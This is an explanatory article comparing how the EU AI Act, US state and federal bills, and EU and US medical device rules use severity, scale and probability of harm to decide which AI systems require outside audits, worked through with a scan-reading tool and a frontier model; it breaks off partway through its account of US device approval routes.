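# Severity and scale of harm as criteria for mandatory audits of AI systems

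## From possible harm to mandatory review

Governments regulate some artificial intelligence (AI) systems more strictly than others, mainly because of how much damage each could do. In the European Union, a spam filter faces almost no legal checks before release, while software that helps doctors diagnose cancer may need an outside body's examination before it can be sold. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws aimed at the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators have to describe the possible damage in words or numbers before they can decide which systems need an audit.

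Severity is how bad a harm is for those it affects, from inconvenience to death. Scale is how many people or how much property a harm affects, whether in one event or in total.

When software that reads medical scans misses a tumour, the mistake can kill, but it affects only one patient. The potential harm is larger with a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models) that could help an attacker make a biological or chemical weapon. Most of its answers harm nobody, but a single one could contribute to an attack that kills many people.

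A review is mandatory when the law requires a developer to undergo it. Companies also volunteer for reviews. As Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House in early December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month. Their voluntary pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

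### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. A flaw that makes the scan reader overlook small tumours is a hazard, and so is a frontier model's knowledge of how to culture a dangerous pathogen. Harm occurs only when somebody suffers. In general usage, risk means the likelihood that a hazard leads to actual harm, as Ebers wrote in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

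European legislators add severity. The EU's 2023 regulation on general product safety, quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry, defines risk as the combination of how probable it is that a hazard causes harm and how severe that harm is. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines risk in nearly the same way in its list of terms, which the European Commission reproduces online as *Article 3*. Neither text prescribes how to combine probability and severity. One method among several is to calculate the expected harm by multiplying each outcome's probability by its size and adding up the results.

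Scale appears in neither definition, and writers on risk often treat it as part of severity. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, describes severity as the magnitude or intensity of negative impacts on a person, an organisation or a whole society. On that usage, a thousand deaths are more severe than one. If scale is measured separately, the two cases are equally severe, because every victim dies, and differ only in the number of victims. A European Parliament draft of the AI Act came closer to separating the two measures. Its definition of "significant risk", reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, lists severity, intensity, probability and duration, and then whether the effects reach an individual, several people or a particular group. Article 3 of the final Act has no such definition.

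Definitions of the most serious outcomes vary even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses "catastrophic" for the top level of its severity scale, which for physical harm means more than one million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

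### One patient and a whole population

When the scan reader misses a tumour, the harm falls on an identifiable patient. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, one death is enough to make an AI malfunction a "serious incident". The same article defines "systemic risk", which covers dangers from the most capable general-purpose models whose effects on public health, safety or society can spread at scale.

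Speed and reversibility matter too. *HALF* (2025), a method for evaluating the fairness of language models by the harm they could do, includes criteria for whether the harm is easy to correct, whether the people affected are already vulnerable, and whether the damage comes at once or builds up. A missed tumour may be past treatment by the time a doctor finds it. Harm that builds up often has no identifiable victim. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give the example of social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly while the total effect is serious.

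The distinction also changes what a probability means because, as Gasiola and colleagues point out, a probability always refers to an event, which can be a single use of a system or a whole year of use by everyone. Suppose the scan reader's errors seriously harm one patient in every 100,000 scans and hospitals run a million scans a year. Each patient then faces a 0.001% probability of serious harm per scan. Over the year, the expected number of patients harmed is ten, and the probability that at least one is harmed is above 99.99%. A maker hoping for light regulation would quote the per-scan figure, while a regulator worried about total harm would quote the annual one.

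There is no comparable record of events to count for the frontier model. Statisticians who estimate probability only from observed frequencies would assign zero probability to an event that has never happened. Bayesian statisticians, who revise a prior estimate as evidence comes in, would assign it some positive probability. Gasiola and colleagues warn that relying on observed frequencies rewards ignorance, since a company that collects little data will observe no harm and can then report no risk. This is a good reason for legislators to consider how bad an outcome would be before considering its probability.

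### Four steps

The laws and bills on AI audits get from a possible harm to a legal duty in four steps, although their drafters seldom set them out in this form:

1. Name a worst case, the gravest outcome that whoever classifies the system must consider, whatever its probability.
2. Sort systems by whether they could bring that outcome about.
3. Choose a measurable trigger, such as a product's stated purpose, the computing power behind a model or a company's revenue, because nobody can read "could kill" off a system directly.
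4. Attach a form of review to the systems that meet the trigger.

Gasiola and colleagues find this order in the AI Act and call it "severity-first". The Act bans police use of live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, with exceptions, and the ban does not depend on an estimate of how often harm would follow. The Act likewise lists uses with grave effects as high-risk. Probability is considered afterwards, when a provider may argue that its system poses no significant risk and so does not belong in the category.

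The order in which a regulator considers severity and probability affects the result. A regulator who screened by probability first would discard the frontier model as too unlikely to cause a disaster, without considering how large the disaster might be. But the severity-first reading is an interpretation. According to the same paper, neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk.

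### Who does the checking

The fourth step can mean very different things. Laws and bills on AI use six main forms of review:

- In a self-assessment, the developer checks its own system against the legal requirements.
- In a third-party conformity assessment, an independent organisation tests or inspects the product against those requirements; in the EU the organisations that member states designate for this work are notified bodies.
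- Under a regulator's approval, a public authority decides whether the product may go on sale or the model may be released.
- A compliance audit is an outside check that a developer follows its own safety framework, meaning its published rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models.
- An adequacy assessment is an outside judgement of whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.
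- In government testing, public officials run tests on the system themselves.

A developer with a weak framework can pass a compliance audit if it does what the framework promises. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would therefore use two kinds of outside check. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, large developers would undergo a compliance audit every year. Very large ones would also have to retain an independent verifier, who would judge whether their safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that version as pending in a House committee, and Trahan has since revised it.

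Two other federal proposals go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. As of early December 2026, none of these proposals was law.

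The case for outside auditors is that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) liken self-assessment to pupils marking their own homework and write that it has a poor record in other industries. They argue that more openness would not be enough because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to examine the whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They therefore have a stake in the demand for audits, though this does not weaken the argument about confidential information.

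### The two examples, step by step

The worst case for the scan reader is that a patient dies because the software missed a disease. EU law sorts the software by the kind of product it is. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* lists AI in the safety components of medical devices among the AI Act's high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. Whether review is mandatory depends on the software's intended purpose, which the maker states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and on the class that medical device law assigns to software with that purpose. Similar image-recognition code for counting crates in a warehouse would not trigger the review. The review is a conformity assessment before sale, carried out by a notified body if the device's class requires it. EU device law is already in force, but the AI Act,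 adopted in 2024, did not yet apply in full when Gasiola and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

The worst case in Illinois's public act is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. One listed way this could happen is that a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The act singles out frontier models as the systems that might do this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text of the bill that became the public act, sets the trigger at more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold measures a model's ability to help with weapons, so a model below the computing threshold might have that ability and one above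 it might lack it.

The engrossed text requires large developers to have an independent party audit their compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer must also publish a report on each new model by the time it deploys it, but no outside body has to clear the model first. In the scan reader's case, the notified body does its review before the first sale. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the governor signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and many of its main duties begin in 2028.

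### Why most systems go without an audit

The most obvious reason not to require audits of every AI system is cost. Estimating how often a system does harm may mean going through billions of user records, running long simulations and tracing effects far downstream. Gasiola and colleagues note that small and medium-sized companies find these expenses hard to absorb. For most software, the effort would bring little benefit. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, classifies the vast majority of AI applications, including spam filters, product suggestions and computer games, as presenting no particular risk. Teichmann adds that regulators leave such systems alone partly to save their own enforcement resources.

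Competent auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues want the number of audit providers to grow quickly without a loss of quality, and they fear that auditing could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise. They describe four levels of audit assurance and consider the upper two not yet feasible. The Illinois bill would further limit who can audit by requiring auditors to have experience with experts in frontier-model safety and barring auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to expect such difficulties, since their bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on the market for independent verifiers.

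Mandatory review can also delay useful systems. An AI scan reader cannot catch tumours while it awaits assessment, so a review that prevents some deaths can also cause others. Supporters of selective rules often speak more broadly of innovation. Scott Franklin, one of the two Republicans who announced the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance that the bill concentrates on a "handful of companies" because not every developer needs the same regulation (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

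All three reasons favour selection, but their strength depends on how well systems are sorted. A system that does slight harm to very many people can look harmless if whoever classifies it considers one use at a time. Providers also have a motive to seek the lower-risk category, and under the AI Act they make part of the judgement themselves. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for the danger that a provider will pick the definition of probability or severity that keeps its system out of the high-risk group and so avoid the duties that come with it.

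## Combining severity, scale and probability

The way legislators combine severity, scale and probability can also change how a system ranks. Regulators and engineers in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and chemicals mostly do this in one of four ways. They calculate expected harm, place risks in a matrix of severity against probability, consider the worst case alone, or limit how often events above a given size may happen.

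Two invented cases show how much the choice matters. In the first, the scan reader again reads a million scans a year and makes one serious error in every 100,000, but now every such error is fatal. In the second, a frontier model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an event that kills 10,000 people.

### Expected harm

Expected harm has a simple formula:

Expected harm = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

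Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, sᵢ is its size (for example, in deaths), and Σ means the sum over all outcomes. The scan reader causes 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 expected deaths a year. The model also causes 1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths a year, so on this measure the two deserve equal attention.

The totals are equal, but the deaths are spread very differently across years. If the scan reader's errors are independent, they kill between 4 and 16 patients in almost every year. The model causes no deaths in 999 years out of 1,000.

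Scale matters because the risk from each unit is multiplied by the number of units in use. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a death through a technical fault. With 1,000 such cars on the road, a death occurs about once a century. With 10 million, about 100 people die every year, although each car is just as safe.

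Because the result is a single quantity, a regulator can compare it with costs or benefits. The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against catastrophic risk calls for something of this kind, and some analysts express cyber risk as an expected yearly loss in money. But the method needs a common unit. Deaths are easy to add up, whereas Teichmann points out that the EU AI Act has no numeric thresholds for acceptable harm to rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. Calculating one total for a system that misses tumours and treats some patients unfairly would require deciding how many unfair decisions equal a death.

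### Severity-by-probability matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with severity levels along one side and probability levels along the other. The analyst puts each risk in a cell, which determines whether the risk is acceptable or needs action. Analysts can use rough judgements where exact figures are missing. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the UK government uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks, and the UN's civil aviation agency recommends one for flight hazards.

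Touzet and colleagues also describe a matrix that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed for AI in 2025. Its severity levels run from marginal to globally catastrophic. To find the probability level, the analyst multiplies three estimates:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose experts estimate a 50% chance that a model can help make a weapon, a 2% chance that somebody then tries within a year, and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000, the figure in the invented case. All three estimates are opinions, and doubling any one of them doubles the result.

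A matrix's ranking of the two systems depends on its design. If the top severity level is "death", both systems belong there, and the scan reader ranks higher because a death is almost certain every year. If the levels continue up to "thousands of deaths", the model ranks higher on severity and the scan reader on probability, so the overall ranking depends on how the designer coloured the two cells. An analyst who uses the probability per scan instead of per year would put the scan reader in a much lower probability column.

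Wide bands also hide large differences. A band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would include versions of the model that cause anywhere from 1 to 100 expected deaths a year. TU Delft notes that a matrix also generally leaves out the cumulative effect of several possible events. A device with twenty separate ways to kill a patient could be rated acceptable on each of them, even if the combined risk was unacceptable.

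### The worst case alone

Regulators can also leave probability out. Safety engineers call this deterministic analysis. They assume that a specified failure has happened and pass the system only if it can withstand that failure. An aircraft maker must show that its aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however rarely engines fail. A nuclear operator must show that the reactor core stays cool after a sudden loss of coolant, even if a safety system breaks down at the same time.

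An audit law that took the same approach would sort systems by their worst case alone, which is 10,000 deaths for the model and one for the scan reader. The ranking would stay the same if the yearly probability of the model's worst case fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion. It would also stay the same if hospitals used the scan reader on ten times as many patients, unless the law required adding up separate errors.

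Much depends on which scenarios count. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that when probabilities are too uncertain to calculate, HSE constructs "credible scenarios", which range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible. For a chemical that might cause cancer, it can assume that exposure does cause cancer and regulate accordingly. But HSE also reported the criticism that decisions based on unrealistic worst cases systematically overestimate risk, alarm the public and cost more than they are worth. Among AI systems, even a spam filter has an imaginable mass-casualty scenario, in which it blocks an evacuation warning.

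A short list of worst cases can also miss the accident that happens. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant resulted from a cascade of equipment failures and human errors, a kind of scenario that had been hard to predict with deterministic analysis. Touzet and colleagues examined five fields, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all five combine deterministic requirements with probabilistic analysis. They recommend the same for advanced AI.

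### Limits on how often large events may happen

The fourth method keeps probability but treats large events separately. It comes from a distinction between individual risk (the yearly chance that a particular person dies) and societal risk (the chance that a single event kills many people). *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction to the risk analyst Chauncey Starr, who observed that the two often conflict.

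The conflict appears in the invented cases, where a patient who has one scan a year faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from the scan reader. If the model's victims could be anyone in a country of 50 million, each resident's risk is 1 in 5 million. Under HSE's guidelines, an imposed risk to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The scan reader's maker would therefore have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, while the model would need little further attention.

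HSE proposed a separate limit for societal risk, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The model would be five times over this limit. The limit would not cover the scan reader, whose errors kill about 50 people every five years but never 50 in a single event.

Regulators can extend such a limit to events of every size with a formula:

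F(N) ≤ C / Nᵃ

F(N) is the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. C is the highest frequency allowed for events that kill at least one person. The exponent a sets how quickly the limit tightens as events get larger. When a = 1, an event with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, so the rule gives no extra weight to large events. When a = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which reflects extra aversion to large events.

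A line with a = 1 through HSE's figure gives C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. The limit for events that kill 10,000 people is then one in a million years, and the model exceeds it by a factor of 1,000. The scan reader also exceeds its limit by a factor of 1,000, because it causes ten fatal events a year and the limit is 0.01 a year. The neutral line therefore ranks the two systems equally, as expected harm does.

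The Netherlands uses a stricter line for hazardous industrial sites, with C = 0.001 and a = 2. If that line applied to AI, the scan reader's risk would be 10,000 times the limit. The limit for 10,000 deaths would be 0.001/10,000², or once in 100 billion years, and the model's risk would be 100 million times that limit.

| Rule | Scan reader | Frontier model | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 10 deaths a year | 10 deaths a year | Neither |
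| Matrix | One death, almost certain each year | 10,000 deaths, 1 in 1,000 a year | Depends on the levels |
| Worst case alone | 1 death | 10,000 deaths | Model |
| HSE limit for 50 or more deaths | Not covered | 5 times over | Model |
| Line with a = 1, C = 0.01 | 1,000 times over | 1,000 times over | Neither |
| Dutch line, a = 2, C = 0.001 | 10,000 times over | 100 million times over | Model |

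The starting point of the line therefore matters as much as its slope, because a rule that starts at one death covers the scan reader and a rule that starts at 50 does not.

Someone also has to choose C. HSE started from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged their risk to the surrounding population just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. HSE warned that the resulting criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crowd crush. They are even less likely to suit software. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* points out that there is no societally accepted risk tolerance for AI. A legislator setting a frequency limit for frontier models would therefore have no comparable accepted risk to start from.

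Even for chemical sites, the limit is less strict than it appears. HSE called its criteria guidelines, and its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-accident sites, records a policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risks. However, legal guidance quoted in HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says that judgements on whether a safety measure is grossly disproportionate should take into account the possibility of many people dying at once.

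The Dutch line applies to each facility separately, and TU Delft shows that it corresponds to a national limit shared among 1,000 sites. A limit on each AI model would need a similar calculation, because ten models that each just met it would together pose ten times the risk of one.

### Should catastrophes count for more?

The two invented systems have the same expected harm. One reason to worry more about the model is that a regulator can learn from the scan reader's mistakes. If hospitals trace the ten deaths a year, there is a record of them, and the maker can correct the software. There is no such record for the model. If its yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that ten years pass without one. If the true figure is ten times higher, that chance is still 90%. A regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from ten uneventful years about which figure is right.

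Irreversibility strengthens the case for reviewing AI systems before release. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that when a harm is irreversible and its size and likelihood are unknown, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. A review before release works in roughly this way, since a developer can still release a model after a delay but cannot recall it once the public has downloaded its files.

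*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) also bases its case for special precautions on human failings. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later. These failings are reasons to calculate expected harm properly, but they do not by themselves justify an exponent above 1.

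A more radical argument is that the calculation may not produce a finite number. Suppose each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event only ten times rarer. Events that kill 100 to 1,000 people then add as much to the total as those that kill 10 to 100, and the total keeps growing as the analyst adds larger events. Such losses are heavy-tailed, or fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

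Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that analysts should expect fat tails whenever they know little about the system that produces a disaster. Extreme events are rare, so analysts cannot estimate their probability precisely from experience, and forecasts should allow for that uncertainty by giving extremes more weight. Weitzman combined this with a standard economic assumption, that the harm from losing another unit of consumption grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption then becomes infinite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

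Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied with a simplified version of the theorem, which shows that a fat tail alone is not enough to make the expected loss infinite. Let c be society's consumption after a disaster. For small c, suppose that the probability density is proportional to cᵏ and the loss of wellbeing to c¹⁻ᵅ, where a lower k means a fatter tail and a higher α means stronger risk aversion. The expected loss is finite only if k + 2 is greater than α. It is finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite with α = 3.5 and k = 1.

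Nordhaus also objected to the assumption of unlimited loss. It implies that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision is one in 10 to the power of a million. The problem disappears if the worst outcome is extremely bad but not infinitely so. Weitzman put a finite, very large value on catastrophe to complete the model, and the results then depended heavily on that value. Harm measured in deaths cannot be infinite, since no event can kill more people than are alive.

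Nordhaus argues that if no available policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice between policies, however large they are. A law that requires an audit because a model might kill 10,000 people therefore also needs some reason to think the audit would make those deaths less likely.

### The cost of extra weight

Giving extra weight to catastrophes lowers the relative priority of preventing deaths that happen one at a time. If a regulator ranked priorities with a = 2, each event would count in proportion to the square of its deaths. Cutting the model's risk by 0.01% would then count as much as preventing all ten deaths the scan reader causes each year, although it would save an average of only 0.001 lives a year.

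HOJ Consulting calculated the monetary costs that such exponents imply. With a = 2, an accident that kills 1,000 people carries an extra cost of about 7 trillion Swiss francs beyond the deaths themselves. With a = 3, the extra cost is 7,000 trillion, while the world's yearly output was below 100 trillion. The consultancy recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents, such as economic disruption, instead of using an exponent to account for them. This seems right for AI too, because a legislator can debate an estimate of panic or lost trust more easily than the choice between a = 1 and a = 2.

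Estimates of small probabilities are also unreliable. If the model's true yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, its expected deaths fall from 10 to 0.1, and the scan reader becomes by far the more harmful of the two. Nobody could tell these cases apart by observation within a lifetime. One response is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of probability.

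Sunstein supports precautions against catastrophe but has repeatedly warned about this. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he wrote that "risks are on all sides of social situations", so a rule of universal precaution forbids every step, including doing nothing. Sunstein (2003) blamed enthusiasm for precaution partly on neglect of probability and partly on neglect of the effects of regulation itself. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which names AI as a possible application, deals with situations where nobody can assign probabilities. In those situations, eliminating the worst case is a serious problem if it imposes high risks and costs, removes large benefits or creates uncertain risks of its own. For example, withholding the frontier model might delay a medical discovery, and the probability of that delay is also unknown.

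The argument from learning is less vulnerable to these objections than the dismal theorem is, because it relies only on the fact that some disasters give no useful warning. It does not require infinite losses or a particular exponent. It supports examining a model before release, but it does not determine how much society should give up to prevent a disaster.

### Why some standards leave probability out

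Some standards omit probability because nobody can estimate it before the software is in use. Engineers can often estimate how quickly a metal part wears out by testing many copies, but software does not wear out. A programming error causes the same failure every time a user supplies the input that triggers it, so the failure rate depends on how often users supply that input.

Testing can only partly establish how likely a fatal error is. To show with 95% confidence that the scan reader's fatal error rate is below 1 in 100,000, a maker would need about 300,000 test scans with no fatal errors. The test scans would also have to resemble those that hospitals will produce, including scans from machines not yet on the market. A software update could make the result obsolete. IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, therefore bases its safety classes on the injury that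 a failure could cause.

HSE took a similar view of other new hazards. It wrote that health and safety regulation is full of cases where the potential severity of the consequences matters more than their probability, and gave the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. But it called for precautions only when there was good reason, from evidence or a plausible causal explanation, to believe that serious harm might occur, and when the uncertainty was too great for a normal risk assessment.

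The probability of harm from frontier models is hard to estimate. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to the missing record of past events and to the way developers make the models, by fitting billions of internal values to data instead of designing the parts one by one. Where the danger is misuse, the probability also depends on what attackers decide to do. Because the models are opaque, deterministic guarantees are hard to obtain too. A developer cannot prove that its model will behave safely, whereas an aircraft maker can demonstrate that a plane will climb on one engine.

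Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare frontier AI with industries that state probabilities. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 0% on whether it expressed its risk tolerance as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability.

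A threshold of this kind shows that harm is possible but leaves out much of what makes it likely, such as who the attackers are and what else they need. Ziosi and colleagues write that this makes safeguards harder to justify and to adjust to the danger. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) made a related criticism of the draft EU AI Act. They argued that its rules could be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others in the same area because its categories depend mainly on broad areas of use.

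## Medical software: what one error can do to a patient

Medical device regulators have graded software by severity of harm for years. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), has applied since May 2021. It has four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, and software's class rises with the harm that one wrong output could do to one patient. The United States has three classes. The number of patients doesn't affect the class in either system, so software that reads scans is in the same class whether ten hospitals use it or ten thousand.

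Manufacturers classify their own devices. They compare each device's intended purpose with 22 rules in an annex to the MDR, according to *Classification of medical devices*, a guide from the Norwegian regulator DMP. Rule 11 is the main rule for software.

### Rule 11

Rule 11 has three branches, according to the text reproduced online by OpenRegulatory, a consultancy for device makers. The first covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, a category that includes most medical AI. The second covers software that monitors bodily processes such as breathing or heart rhythm. The third puts all other medical device software in class I.

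| What the software is for | What could happen | Class | Notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Death or irreversible harm to health | III | Yes |
| Decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Serious harm to health, or surgery | IIb | Yes |
| Decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Anything less | IIa | Yes |
| Monitoring vital signs | Changes that could mean immediate danger | IIb | Yes |
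| Monitoring other bodily processes | Anything less | IIa | Yes |
| Any other medical purpose | Not considered | I | No |

Decision software can harm patients indirectly, when a doctor or patient acts on its output, and its class depends on what that decision "may cause". The rule sets no minimum probability for that harm. A false alarm counts as well as a missed disease. If the scan-reading software mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour and a surgeon operates, the surgery alone is enough for class IIb.

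Read literally, the rule would put a great deal of software in class III and leave very little in class I, since almost any wrong medical decision can kill somebody in unlucky circumstances. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), written by representatives of the member states under a Commission chair, gives one example of class I software, an app that predicts fertile days for a couple trying to conceive. If the maker sells an app for contraception, Rule 15 puts it in class IIb. Both apps may do the same calculation, but an error could lead to an unwanted pregnancy for someone using the app as contraception, rather than a month's delay in conceiving.

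Software that controls a machine is in the same class as the machine, so a program that steers a surgical robot is in class IIa or IIb, depending on the robot's class. If several rules cover the software, the highest class applies. Both points come from *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper by COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies.

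The boundary between classes I and IIa matters most for audits. In class I, the maker itself declares that its product meets the requirements, although a notified body checks certain aspects of some products, such as a measuring function. From class IIa upwards, a notified body audits the maker's quality management system. It also examines technical documents for a sample of the maker's products in classes IIa and IIb, and for every product in class III. Class III devices also need a clinical investigation (a study in patients) unless an exception applies. AI software that needs a notified body generally also counts as high-risk under the AI Act.

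Not all software on sale has been through this. Most medical software was in class I under the EU's previous rules. Products from that time can stay on the market until the end of 2028 without an MDR certificate, if their makers applied to a notified body in time and have not changed them significantly.

### The patient's condition and the software's influence

The member states' guidance narrows Rule 11 with a matrix that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published in 2014. One side of the matrix is the patient's situation:

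- In a critical situation, accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious harm.
- In a serious situation, accurate diagnosis matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or timely treatment matters for limiting long-term irreversible harm.
- In a non-serious situation, accuracy is important but does not decide whether the patient suffers such harm.

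The other side is how much the software's output influences care. Software "treats or diagnoses" when somebody will act on its output immediately or soon. It "drives clinical management" when it helps a doctor reach a diagnosis, choose the next test or decide which patient to see first. It "informs clinical management" when it gathers information or lists options without prompting action soon.

Each cell below gives the IMDRF category, then the MDR class that the guidance assigns to it. IMDRF categories run from I to IV, with IV the highest, so IMDRF category III is not the same as MDR class III.

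| Patient's situation | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV / class III | III / class IIb | II / class IIa |
| Serious | III / class IIb | II / class IIa | I / class IIa |
| Non-serious | II / class IIa | I / class IIa | I / class IIa |

This matrix replaces the probability used in an ordinary risk matrix with a measure of how directly an error reaches the patient, so nobody has to estimate how often the software is wrong. The measure is a rough substitute for probability because a doctor who treats the output as one piece of evidence among several has a better chance of noticing a mistake.

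The matrix lowers the class of some dangerous products. Software that helps a doctor decide which stroke patient to treat first could cause a death if it ranked the patients wrongly, which puts it in class III on the wording of Rule 11. On the matrix, it drives management in a critical situation, so it falls into class IIb. A maker who relies on that result takes some legal risk, because MDCG states that its guidance is not legally binding and a notified body could take a stricter view of a particular product. MDCG revised the guidance in June 2025 (European Commission, *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1*, 2025).

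Six of the nine cells in the matrix lead to class IIa and none lead to class I, so a notified body reviews software that lists treatment options for a mild rash as well as software that helps to diagnose a serious disease.

### IEC 62304 and the probability of failure

A device's legal class determines who checks it. For how carefully to design and test the code, most manufacturers follow a separate standard, IEC 62304, which has three software safety classes. In the 2006 edition, software belonged to class A if no injury was possible, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Makers had to assume that the software would fail when they chose a class.

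An amendment in 2015 kept that assumption but added a test of acceptable risk. A maker now goes through these steps:

1. Set the probability that the software fails at 1.
2. Decide whether the failure could contribute to a hazardous situation. If it could not, the software is in class A.
3. Take into account safeguards outside the software, such as a hardware limit, a second independent program or a clinical procedure. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software is still in class A.
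4. If the risk is unacceptable, use the worst possible injury. A non-serious injury means class B, and death or serious injury means class C.

Probability counts again in the third step, as part of the remaining risk. The probability that the software fails is still taken to be 1, but the maker can argue that a failure would seldom harm a patient. Suppose a radiologist also reads every scan and catches 99 of every 100 tumours that the software misses. The probability that a failure harms the patient then falls to 1 in 100. For a fatal disease that would probably still be unacceptable, and the software would remain in class C, though a better safeguard could put the same code in class A.

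The safety class determines how much engineering work the maker must do. For class A, the maker must document the requirements and test the whole system. Class B adds a documented architecture and checks on individual software units, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit. A notified body reviews these records if the device's legal class requires one, but IEC 62304 does not require an outside audit.

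### American classes and routes to market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, reviews most devices itself. It classifies each type of device by how much regulation the agency needs to be reasonably sure that the device is safe and effective.

General controls, such as registering the product, running a quality system and reporting injuries, are enough for class I devices. Most class I devices need no review before sale. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements for one type of product, such as a particular accuracy test. A device is class III if even special controls may not be enough and it sustains life, is important in preventing serious illness or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury.

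Severity therefore affects a device's class less directly than under Rule 11. A device whose errors could kill can still be in class II if the FDA believes that tests, labels and training can control the danger.

A maker whose device needs review takes one of three main routes:

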